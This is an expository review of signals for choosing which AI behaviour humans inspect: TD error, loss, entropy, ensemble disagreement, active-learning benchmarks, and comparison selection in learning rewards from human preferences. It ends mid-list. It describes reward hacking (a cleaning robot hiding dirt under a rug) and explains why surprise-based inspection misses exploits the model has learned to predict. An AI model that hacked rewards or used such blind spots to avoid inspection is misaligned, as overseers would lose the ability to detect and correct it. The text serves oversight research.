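# Using a model's own prediction errors to decide which behaviour humans should inspect

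## What can be inspected, and which signals can choose it

People who build AI systems check them partly by reading records of what the systems did, but these records accumulate much faster than anyone can read them. A single training run can contain many thousands of attempts at a task, so reviewers need a rule for choosing which few to read. The simplest rule is to choose at random. Other rules use numbers that training or ordinary use already produces, such as the gap between the reward a model predicted and the reward it received, on the theory that behaviour the model predicted badly is more likely to be worth inspecting. Whether the theory holds depends on which number is used and what the reviewers want to learn.

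*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses training with a "limited oversight budget", using a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's owners care how happy a user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Training therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass that check by pushing the mess under the rug. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

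Suppose the robot attempts to clean an office 10,000 times in a training run, and its designers have time to inspect 200 of those attempts. This inspection budget is 2% of the run.

### The parts of a training run

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the robot so that its later actions earn more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the standard terms. The policy is the function that chooses the next action from the current situation. When the system is a language model, the policy is the model itself and its actions are the words it writes. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting situation to one that ends the interaction, and its written record is a transcript. Episodes vary in length. Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot, which both sides can prolong.

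A program can assign rewards using a fixed test, such as a count of visible dirt. When no such test exists, developers often train a reward model on human judgements and use it instead of people to score behaviour.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some point in the episode onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. A value function V(s) estimates the return still to come from situation s. It is usually another learned model, which improves alongside the policy and can be badly wrong early in training or in situations the policy seldom reaches. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with some difference between them, commonly their random starting weights or the portion of the data each one receives.

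Reviewers can inspect a whole episode, a few seconds from the middle of one, a pair of outputs to compare, or a single training example with its label. The signals also attach to different units. If a signal has a value at every step, ranking episodes by it requires reducing those values to one number per episode. Using the largest value brings up episodes with one strange moment, which an average would obscure in a long episode.

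### Signals that wait for the outcome

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares two estimates of the return that a value function makes one step apart. After an action takes the system from situation s to situation s′ and brings reward r, the error is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are the newer estimate, which includes one observed reward, and the last term is the older estimate. Suppose V was 0.9 before the robot opened a cupboard and 0.1 just after, with no reward for the step. With γ at 1, the TD error is 0 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, a sharp fall in expected return. Computing the error requires the reward for the step, the situation that followed and a value function, but nothing from later in the episode, so the error is available while the robot is still cleaning. Murphy contrasts this with Monte Carlo estimation, which compares V(s) with the actual return and so has to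 wait until the episode ends.

Advantage measures how much better an action or output did than a baseline led one to expect:

return − baseline

Computing an advantage requires a baseline and either the finished return or an estimate of it. The baseline is commonly V(s), though some language model training uses the average score of a group of outputs for the same prompt.

The advantage can be estimated from TD errors. A standard method, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the TD errors from the current step onwards and shrinks the later ones by a factor λ (lambda) as well as by γ. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that λ = 0 leaves only the one-step TD error. At λ = 1, the sum over a complete episode equals the return minus V(s), because each later value estimate is added at one step and subtracted at the next. Murphy notes that errors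 in the value function carry over to the one-step version, while the full sum includes all the randomness of the episode.

This cancelling can hide large errors from a reviewer. If the robot's value estimates are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1, the TD errors are −0.8, +0.8 and +0.1. They sum to 0.1, which is the advantage at the first step (the return of 1 minus the initial estimate of 0.9). A reviewer who ranks episodes by that advantage would pass over this one, but ranking by the largest absolute TD error would lead them to the cupboard.

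The sign of a reward prediction error can be kept or ignored. A large positive error marks an outcome better than the estimate, as would happen when the model first finds an exploit of the reward. A large negative error marks an attempt that scored worse than estimated. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) calls the error without its sign the "unsigned reward prediction error" and lists it as one of 18 definitions of surprise.

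Outside reinforcement learning the usual prediction error is the loss, the number that training tries to lower. For a model that outputs probabilities, the common choice on a single example is the cross-entropy loss:

−log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to y, the answer in the data, for the input x. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0.15 bits for an answer the model gave 90% and 6.6 bits for one it gave 1%. Computing the loss requires the answer, so for most human-labelled data a person has already looked at the item. Text prediction doesn't need a human label, because the next word of the document is the answer.

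Modirshanechi and colleagues list the same formula as Shannon surprise. They call two measures "indistinguishable" if one always rises with the other. Such measures put items in the same order, so reviewers would get the same 200 items from either one. One minus p(y | x) and the cross-entropy loss are indistinguishable in this sense.

All these signals are forms of surprise, meaning prediction error measured once the outcome or label is known. A fault that happens often enough stops being surprising. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) derives the expected sum of future TD errors from a given situation. The terms cancel as before, leaving the true value minus the estimated value, which is zero once the estimate is perfect. If the robot has swept dirt under the rug for a thousand episodes and collected the reward each time, the value function has probably learned to predict that reward,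 and those episodes then bring no more surprise on average than episodes in which it cleans properly. Other faults go undetected because the reward never registered them. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way, and the formula for the TD error has no term for the vase.

### Signals that need no outcome

Uncertainty is a model's doubt before the outcome or label is known, and a developer can compute it for items that no person has seen. The commonest measure for a single model is predictive entropy:

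−Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

Entropy is a sum over all the possible answers. Computing it requires the input and a model that outputs probabilities. With two possible answers, the entropy is 1 bit if each has a probability of 50%, and 0.08 bits if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. Uncertainty sampling means inspecting the most uncertain items first.

Entropy is the model's expected loss if its probabilities are right. When they are wrong, the actual loss can be very different. For example, a model that puts 99% on the wrong one of two answers has an entropy of 0.08 bits but a loss of 6.6 bits once the label is known. Confident mistakes like this are fairly common. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) includes a photograph that an image classifier wrongly labelled a stone wall with a probability of almost 88%. Uncertainty sampling would give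 such mistakes low priority for inspection.

An ensemble offers a second measure, the variance of its members' predictions:

(1/M) Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

M is the number of models, fₘ(x) is the prediction of model m, and f̄(x) is their average. If five reward models score an episode 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.084. If all five score it 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. This method requires training and running all five models. Agreement between them doesn't prove that the score is correct, because models trained on the same misleading labels can all make the same mistake.

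### Doubt that more data would remove

Only some kinds of doubt are worth collecting labels for. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't know Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases, but only the second question can be settled, by looking in a dictionary. Doubt due to noise is called aleatoric, or irreducible, and doubt due to missing knowledge is called epistemic, or reducible. *Machine Learning*, a 2025 review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms, draws much the same distinction and links reducible doubt to doubt about a model's parameters.

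Entropy from a single model mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty. An ensemble can, in principle, separate them. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the irreducible part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the reducible part is the difference, which measures how much the members disagree. For the coin, two models both answer 50–50, so the total and the members' average are both 1 bit and the difference is zero. For "kichwa", suppose one model gives 99% to "head" and the other gives 99% to "tail". The averaged prediction is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, which leaves a difference of 0.92 bits. Ranking by total entropy treats the two questions alike, while ranking by disagreement sends only "kichwa" to the reviewers.

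The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one feature can become separable when the model sees a second, so what looks like noise may come from describing the items with too few features. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) notes that researchers often treat disagreement between human annotators as irreducible noise, although clearer guidelines can reduce it.

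*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a harder objection and supports it with a proof. In its example, all the training data come from region A, where the labels are fair coin flips that do not depend on a hidden switch. That switch fixes the label in region B. No amount of data from A reveals the switch's setting, but one label from B does. The standard measure therefore counts the uncertainty about B as entirely epistemic, even though it fails the standard definition, which requires that more training data would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the kind of data one can collect. If only a small share of the data comes from B, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. For people inspecting a training run, more samples from the same run will do little to resolve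 uncertainty about a situation the run rarely reaches, but creating that situation deliberately might resolve it quickly.

Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead of missing knowledge. In one regime, the members converge on the same prediction even though real doubt remains. In another, the differences between their predictions are left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines how large they are. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had called ensemble variance a good indicator of epistemic uncertainty. Both of Young's regimes are idealised, and an actual ensemble may fall between them, so it seems fair to keep disagreement as a candidate signal but require evidence in each case that it picks the right items.

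### Three aims, three measures of success

Inspection can help train a model with fewer labels. Amodei and colleagues proposed a setting for this purpose in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, either a random subset or ones it requests. Their suggested first experiment shows the reward on a random 10%. Success is measured by how well the agent then performs across all episodes, for a given number of labels. The setting does not involve counting faults or estimating how common they are.

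Reviewers who want to find faults instead measure how many they find within the budget, and what share of all the faults that is. A convenient summary is lift, the fault rate among the selected items divided by the fault rate among all items. A lift of 1 means the selection did no better than choosing at random. Computing lift requires the overall fault rate, which a developer with a new training run doesn't know, though an experimenter who planted the faults does. Lift also counts thirty copies of one bug as thirty separate finds.

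The remaining aim is to estimate accurately how common faults are. Random sampling suits this well because the fault rate in the sample equals the true rate on average. If a signal is used to select items that look suspicious, the sample will normally overstate the rate, unless the analyst knows each item's chance of selection and weights the faults found to correct for it.

### The 200 inspections

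We can suppose that 100 of the 10,000 episodes in the earlier example are faulty. In 60 of them, something surprising happens, such as the robot jamming halfway through or discovering a trick that raises its score. The other 40 are rug episodes, which the value function has long since learned to predict.

A random sample of 200 episodes contains 2 faults on average. The chance that it contains at least one is about 87%, so roughly one time in eight the designers would inspect their whole budget and find no faults. If they instead inspect the 200 episodes ranked highest by a surprise signal, and 30 of the surprising faults are among them, the fault rate in the selection is 15% against 1% in the run, a lift of 15. The signal is then very effective at finding surprising faults, but this lift doesn't show that it finds other kinds.

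The selection contains none of the 40 rug episodes. The lottery selects 0.8 of them on average and includes at least one slightly more than half the time. A better surprise signal would not help find them. If the top 200 held all 60 surprising faults, the lift would rise to 30, but the selection would still contain no rug episodes.

The signal's 15% is fifteen times too high as an estimate of how common faults are. The random sample gives the right estimate on average, but an imprecise one. About 95% of such samples contain between 0 and 4 faults, so the estimate would usually fall between 0% and 2%. A reward model trained on the signal's 200 labels would receive 30 examples of faults but none of dirt under a rug, so it would presumably keep scoring that as a clean floor.

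## Text and image classification: uncertainty sampling against random sampling

Researchers have compared selection rules with random sampling since the 1990s, mostly in classification, where a model assigns each item to a class, such as a news story to a topic. They usually aim to train the model with fewer labels, and call this active learning because the partly trained model influences which examples people label next. They rarely count faults in these tests, but the tests are the longest record of what happens when a model's uncertainty is used to choose what people examine.

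### The active learning loop

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, started from a problem with rare classes. If 1 news story in 1,000 belongs to a class and people can label 500 stories, a random sample will probably contain no members of the class (the chance is about 61%), and a classifier can't learn a class from no examples. Their alternative is a loop that most later work has kept:

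1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Run it on every item in the unlabelled pool and score each item.
3. Ask people to label the items with the highest scores.
4. Add the new labels to the training data, train a new classifier, and return to step 2.

Uncertainty sampling scores each item by how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. With two classes, uncertainty is greatest when the estimated probability is 50%. Almost all tests of the selection and labelling loop are simulations, in which researchers hide the labels in an already labelled dataset and reveal each one when the sampling rule selects its item.

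Lewis and Gale used a pool of 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press and ten rare categories, the most common of which covered 0.49% of the pool. Each run began with 3 headlines from the category and added four labels in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged headlines that belong to the category with the share of the category's headlines that the classifier flags. For a category about bonds, F1 was 0.146 after ten labels and 0.636 after 999. Random sampling usually needed at least 100,000 labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases it needed 500 times as many.

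The 500-fold figure probably overstates the method's advantage. In six of the ten categories, 999 selected labels produced a better classifier than all 319,463 labels (for bonds, the full set reached only 0.509). More data shouldn't make a classifier worse, and Lewis and Gale suspected that their procedure for choosing which words to use as evidence worked badly on large training sets. Any rule that can find members of rare categories also has an advantage over random sampling. But that can't fully explain the result, because a rule that picked the headlines most likely to belong to the category did much less well. On stories about Burma, it reached 0.201, against 0.653 for uncertainty sampling.

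### Query by committee

A single classifier may underestimate its own uncertainty. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed query by committee, a method that uses disagreement between classifiers instead. The classifiers come from the version space, the set of all classifiers that fit every label collected so far. For each new item, the algorithm draws two classifiers at random from this set and requests a label only if their predictions differ.

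A simple case shows why this can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose each item is a number between 0 and 1, and the class changes at an unknown threshold. The labels collected so far confine the threshold to a gap between two labelled items. Every classifier in the version space gives the same label to any item outside the gap, so labelling those items adds nothing, and random sampling wastes more of its labels on them as the gap shrinks. Classifiers differ only on items inside the gap, and labelling one of those removes about 40% of the gap on average. About 14 such labels reduce the gap to a thousandth of the original range, whereas random sampling needs roughly 2,000.

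Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby extended the result to a wide range of classifiers. They proved that the number of labels the algorithm requests grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of random items it has looked at, while its error rate falls in proportion to 1/m. The error rate therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels.

Lewis and Gale pointed out that the proof assumes the labels contain no mistakes, some classifier in the set is always right, and classifiers can be drawn at random from the version space. They thought all three assumptions were problematic for real tasks. In the threshold example, a single wrong label can leave the true threshold outside the gap, and all later label requests then fall in the wrong place. The proof doesn't cover practical versions, which train several models on random resamples of the labelled data and select the items on which the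 models disagree most.

### Gains that depend on the dataset and the model

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested the approach on four text datasets of about 4,000 to 11,000 documents. The tasks included telling positive from negative film reviews and sorting questions by subject. The study used three models (a support vector machine and two neural networks) and three selection rules: entropy, a committee of ten models, and BALD, which runs one neural network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers differ.

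Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of the comparisons. At least one rule beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training set size, but someone with a new dataset has to choose a rule in advance. Checking the choice requires a fairly large random sample, which uses up the labels that the rule was meant to save. A bad choice can do much worse than random sampling. On the question dataset, one of the neural networks reached an accuracy of 70.9% when trained on a randomly chosen tenth of the pool, but 62.8% when the tenth was chosen by committee. With a fifth of the pool, the same network reached 79.8% using BALD and 76.1% using random sampling. Most differences were much smaller.

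Lowell and colleagues also tested training one model on data chosen by another. This is common in practice, since labelled datasets tend to outlast the models they were built for. The second model did better with the selected data than with random data in only 37.5% of cases. On film reviews, for example, a neural network reached 67.2% with random labels and 65.1% with labels selected for the support vector machine. An item close to one model's boundary may be far from another's, and the selected set no longer resembles the pool. But for recognising names of people and places in text, active learning gave consistent gains of up to about 1.7 points, even after a change of model.

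### Groups of outliers that attract selection

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The methods gave little or no improvement over random sampling, and some did worse. This was also true with larger starting sets and with simpler datasets that had only 20 possible answers.

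To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on a whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to each question's correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout. They read 100 such questions from two datasets and found that every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, or were too vague to have one answer. The researchers call these groups collective outliers, because each question looks ordinary alone but the group differs from the rest of the data.

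The active methods chose a large share of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only when few were left, whereas random sampling chose each kind in proportion to its share of the pool. When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random sampling. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but removing them isn't a practical remedy, because identifying them required labels for the entire pool.

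Selecting questions by disagreement, as BALD does, didn't prevent this problem. In principle, BALD should skip questions whose uncertainty no data can remove, like the coin toss in the previous section. But a more capable model could answer a question about the words on a car. These models couldn't learn to answer such questions, and their answers still varied enough that BALD selected them.

The same behaviour could be useful to a reviewer who is looking for faults. Such a reviewer wants to find clusters of questions that a model keeps getting wrong, and a rule that selects these questions more often than they occur in the pool has a lift above 1. A rule that chooses worse training data than random sampling may therefore still be good at finding failures.

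### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

The largest benchmark, *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025), tested about 4.6 million combinations of settings on 92 datasets, with 28 implementations of selection rules. Overall, only the margin rules, which select the items whose two most probable classes are closest in probability, ranked above random sampling. Margin and entropy give the same ranking with two classes but can differ with more. For example, an item with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 0% and 0% has the smallest possible margin, but one with 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% has higher entropy. On most datasets the rules differed by less than 1%, and none did well on all of them.

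Gonsior and colleagues also offer an explanation for decades of contradictory findings. When they drew random subsets of their own results, those with fewer than about 2,000 combinations of settings often ranked the rules very differently from the full set. Several earlier studies they list were smaller than that. Software details also mattered, since two implementations of the same rule produced results with a correlation of only 44.5%. Their benchmark is limited to tabular data and simple models, and it counted any run that crashed or took more than five minutes a round as zero, which penalises slow rules.

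*On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison for text, covering 350 set-ups on five datasets. Active learning did worse than random sampling 51.8% of the time. Margin sampling, the best of the four selection rules, did worse 38.5% of the time. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and the most capable model tested, active learning did worse than random sampling only 7.7% of the time, but its average gain was only about 1%.

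Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from noise. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that published results for random sampling differ by up to 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings, so a comparison with one random run is weak evidence.

Newer tests have not produced a general winner. In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), a rule based on uncertainty beat random sampling with every model on two text datasets. In *ALINC* (2026), which uses data in the form of networks, entropy and margin failed to beat random sampling on average, although both clearly beat it on one of the four datasets. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), entropy and random sampling were among the methods that lost most often. Image results may not carry over to other data. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) found that choosing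 the items whose highest predicted probability was lowest worked well on images, but no two kinds of data shared the same three best methods.

Nearly all these simulations treat the stored labels as correct. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, instead paid nine or ten people to label 3,000 texts from each of three datasets, and trained the language model BERT on their answers. No method was consistently best. The human labels were less accurate for items chosen by entropy than for random ones: about 66% correct against 71% for news articles, 67% against 72% for financial complaints, and 50% against 57% for film plots. These averages come from only three runs, but the difference is in the same direction in all three datasets. Texts that a model is uncertain about often seem to be hard for people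 too.

Items the model is unsure about can also take more work to annotate. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on animal sound recordings, margin sampling raised the score from 0.390 to 0.399, while annotation effort rose by 31%. An inspection budget measured in number of items would leave out this extra work.

### Errors made with confidence

Uncertainty sampling can find errors efficiently and still miss many of them. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 items, giving its label a probability of 60% on 1,000 of them and 98% on the other 9,000, and these probabilities are accurate. It then makes 400 errors on the doubtful items and 180 on the confident ones. People who inspect 200 of the doubtful items will find about 80 errors, compared with about 12 in a random 200, which is a lift of almost 7. But they would have to inspect all 1,000 doubtful items before seeing any of the 180 confident errors,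 and there would be more of these if the classifier were overconfident.

Researchers call confident errors unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces them to a mismatch between the training data and the cases a model meets later. If every dog in the training photographs is black, a classifier may be almost certain that a white dog is a cat. A high loss would expose the mistake, but the loss can't be computed until someone labels the picture.

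One way to find these errors is to pay people to look for them. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to submit items that a classifier would get wrong, and paid them more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. Many of the confident mistakes were systematic errors in particular regions of the data, so finding one can lead to others. Workers can also submit cases that are missing from the developer's pool. But because workers choose what to submit, their submissions can't be used to estimate how common the errors are in ordinary use.

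Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search within a pool. Their method groups similar items and uses reinforcement learning to decide which group a person should check next, based on what earlier checks found. It works without access to the model's internals, but a person must supply the correct answers. It also depends on confident errors clustering together. If they were spread evenly, finding an error in one group would not help the method choose where to look next, and it would do no better than random checks of confident predictions.

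*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. An algorithm first learns readable rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions. Workers then see a rule and look for examples that contradict it. They don't have to guess how the model works, but they may miss errors that the rules describe poorly.

### Adding diversity or random items

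The most common response to the weaknesses of uncertainty sampling is to select items that differ from one another. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) describes several methods for doing this, most of which use embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together. Core-Set repeatedly picks the item farthest from those already labelled. TypiClust divides the pool into clusters and picks typical items from them, while ProbCover picks items with many close neighbours. BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty by representing each item by the change it would cause in the model's last layer, then choosing a varied set.

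These methods have some of the best recent results. Core-Set scored 0.460 on the animal recordings in *BioDCASE*, far above both random and margin sampling, and TypiClust beat random sampling in 97.4% of comparisons in *ALINC*. They can also start without any labels. *MedCAL-Bench* (2025), which tests methods for choosing a first batch of medical images to label, excludes uncertainty sampling because reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to obtain at that stage.

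Selecting for diversity can also fail badly. On visual questions, Core-Set did no better than the other methods because it favours items unlike the rest of the pool, which include unanswerable questions. A rule that favours typical items should select fewer outliers, but a group that makes up a quarter of the pool would presumably form its own clusters. Selection usually takes little computing time. On news articles, Totakura and colleagues needed about 4 seconds to select a random batch, 13 with entropy, 26 with BADGE and 36 with Core-Set. Selection can be impractical on very large pools, and Karamcheti and colleagues had to leave Core-Set out for their largest model.

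Where human labels are unreliable, part of the budget can go towards having several people label the same item. The most accurate method in Totakura and colleagues' tests on film plots did this. It covered only about 4 items a round, compared with 20 for random sampling, but about 3 of the 4 labels were correct.

Random items can be used to estimate a classifier's accuracy. Lewis and Gale noted that people need this estimate to know when to stop labelling, and that a sample chosen for uncertainty can't provide it directly. Weighting the results can correct for this if the rule selects items at random, giving more uncertain items a higher probability, but not if it takes the 200 most uncertain items, because the confident items then have no chance of selection.

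People can instead reserve part of the budget for a random sample. In the earlier example of 10,000 predictions, they might inspect 150 doubtful items and 50 random ones, and would find about 63 errors instead of 80. The 50 random items would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points on a true rate of 5.8%, twice what 200 random items would give. Those 50 items would include an average of 0.9 confident errors.

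## Video clips of game and robot agents: choosing by disagreement between reward models

Classification usually starts from a fixed pool of items, but an agent learning a game keeps producing new behaviour, which changes as it learns. Paul Christiano's 2016 post "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning" describes the labelling problem this creates. It proposes a setting in which the agent sees its reward on only some episodes, either random ones or ones it requests. Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, adopted this setting for their experiments.

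*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a related system in which agents never see the true reward. People watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better behaviour, and a reward model learns from their answers. The paper compares choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models with choosing them at random.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

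Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A selection rule picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and a person compares them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. Comparisons took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

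The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much as chess ratings do when predicting the winner of a game. Only the difference between the totals matters. A lead of 1 gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 4 gives it a 98% chance. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better, the system assumes that 10% of answers are random, which limits any prediction to 95%. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the answers people gave.

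The system chooses which pairs to show by measuring disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, much as query by committee does. Each model trains on its own random resample of the comparisons. An appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives the usual settings as three reward models and ten times as many candidate pairs as people will see. Every model predicts which clip a person will prefer in each candidate pair, and people see the 10% of pairs whose predictions have the highest variance across the models. A pair gets no priority if all three models give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, because the models agree, as with the coin toss described earlier.

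### The test against random pairs

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. All these agents used the disagreement rule, so their success doesn't show whether the rule helped.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that picked pairs at random and kept everything else the same, including the three reward models. A program with access to the true reward gave the labels instead of a person. They averaged results over five runs per robotics task, with 700 labels per run, and three runs per Atari game, with 5,500 labels per run. They called their rule of choosing by disagreement "a crude approximation" and wrote that in some tasks it "actually impairs performance". *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke,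 2019) describes the same results as better than random choice on some tasks, not significantly different on others, and worse on the rest. With three to five runs per task, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The experiment also suggests that the timing of the comparisons matters. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. A reward model trained only on early play has no examples of this behaviour. A few random clips of the current agent would have shown it, because the agent was doing it constantly.

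Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes choosing the shortest length at which viewing time increased roughly linearly with clip length. The paper also puts the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. A rule that halved the number of labels would have saved $18, minus the cost of training extra reward models. The saving would be larger for work that takes an expert an hour to judge.

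### Why disagreement can choose badly

Resolving a disagreement between reward models doesn't always change the agent's behaviour. For example, the models might disagree about which of two falls is worse long after a robot has learned not to fall. Settling that disagreement would improve the reward model without changing how the robot walks. Taking clips from recent behaviour reduces this problem, but recent clips can still differ in ways that don't affect what the agent should do next.

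The variance is also a rough estimate when it comes from only three models. If their predictions followed a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate would be as large as the true variance. Selecting the tenth of pairs with the highest estimates therefore favours pairs whose estimates happened to be too high.

Choosing many pairs at once can also be inefficient, because the pairs with the highest variance may all test the same thing, and after one answer the rest could add little. Variance also doesn't measure what one comparison implies about others. Clarke points out that if a person has already preferred clip A to clip B, learning that they prefer B to C also shows that they prefer A to C. Comparing two unrelated clips, D and E, gives no extra answer, even if the models disagree about them more.

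A different rule, information gain, measures how much an answer should reduce the doubt about the reward model. It is the reducible part of the uncertainty from the coin and "kichwa" example, the entropy of the average prediction minus the models' average entropy. Like variance, it is zero when all the models agree, but the two measures can rank other pairs differently. Suppose three reward models give clip 1 these chances of being preferred:

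| | Predictions | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 30%, 50%, 70% | 0.027 | 0.08 bits |
| Second pair | 1%, 1%, 28% | 0.016 | 0.13 bits |

Variance ranks the first pair higher, but the second has more information gain. Either answer on the first pair is fairly compatible with all three models, while a preference for clip 1 in the second would be strong evidence against two of them.

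Information gain counts everything an answer reveals about the reward model, including facts the agent will never use, whereas the value of information is how much better the agent would perform after learning the answer. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be ideal to choose pairs by their expected value of information, but left this to later work. Estimating that value is hard because it requires predicting how the policy would change after each possible answer.

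### When choosing helps

Active choice had already worked with simpler reward functions. In a driving simulator study described by Clarke, Bıyık and Sadigh assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of five features, such as the distance to the edge of the road. Their method chose each comparison to rule out as many of the remaining weightings as possible. Neural networks have far more parameters, and their uncertainty is harder to calculate.

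Clarke tested seven possible reasons for the mixed results with neural networks. In the first experiments, Clarke used CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and again replaced the person with a program. Information gain did no better than random choice, averaged over 40 runs. Results varied so much that Clarke needed this many runs, about ten times as many as Christiano and colleagues had used, to get a reasonably small standard error.

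Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch reduced the number of labels needed, even with random choice. Choosing one pair at a time instead of ten improved information gain, which is consistent with batches containing redundant pairs. Even with both changes, none of the four selection rules did significantly better than random choice. A different method of estimating uncertainty made no significant difference either.

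To check whether the uncertainty estimates were useless, Clarke filled half the candidate pool with copies of a single pair. Random choice then needed many more labels because it kept choosing copies, while information gain needed about as many as before. This showed that the estimates were good enough to avoid exact repeats. Clarke's preferred explanation for why information gain didn't help in the normal task is that CartPole is too easy. It takes only about 30 comparisons to solve, and a reward model trained on so few estimates its own uncertainty poorly.

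Results from a second environment, a grid of 16 cells, support this explanation. In the easy version, the agent only had to reach a goal cell, and it did so in 17% of clips when moving at random. Information gain had no advantage over random choice, though Clarke ran this test only once. The harder version added a cell of lava next to the goal. About 95% of clips then earned no reward, 4% ended in lava and 1% reached the goal. In this version, both information gain and disagreement needed fewer labels than random choice, averaged over three runs.

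Clarke concludes that active choice should help when a task needs many labels and informative clips are rare, provided some reach the candidate pool. Suppose 1% of clips show the agent reaching the goal, and people will compare 5 pairs. Five random pairs contain 10 clips, so the chance that at least one shows the goal is about 10%. If a rule instead chooses the 5 from 50 candidate pairs, it has 100 clips to draw on, and the chance that the pool includes the goal is 63%. But the pool can easily contain no informative clips. If only 1 clip in 10,000 shows the goal, the chance that the pool includes one is just 1%, however good the rule is. Searching every possible pair is impractical, since 1,000 clips make almost 500,000 pairs.

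In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues extended the system and tested it on nine Atari games. Clarke notes that they dropped the disagreement rule and went back to choosing pairs at random. They also added expert demonstrations and changed the learning algorithm, so their results don't show whether dropping the rule helped or hurt.

### Relevant and varied pairs

Several later methods kept a reward-model ensemble and tried to choose from it more carefully. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO* (2025), combine three steps:

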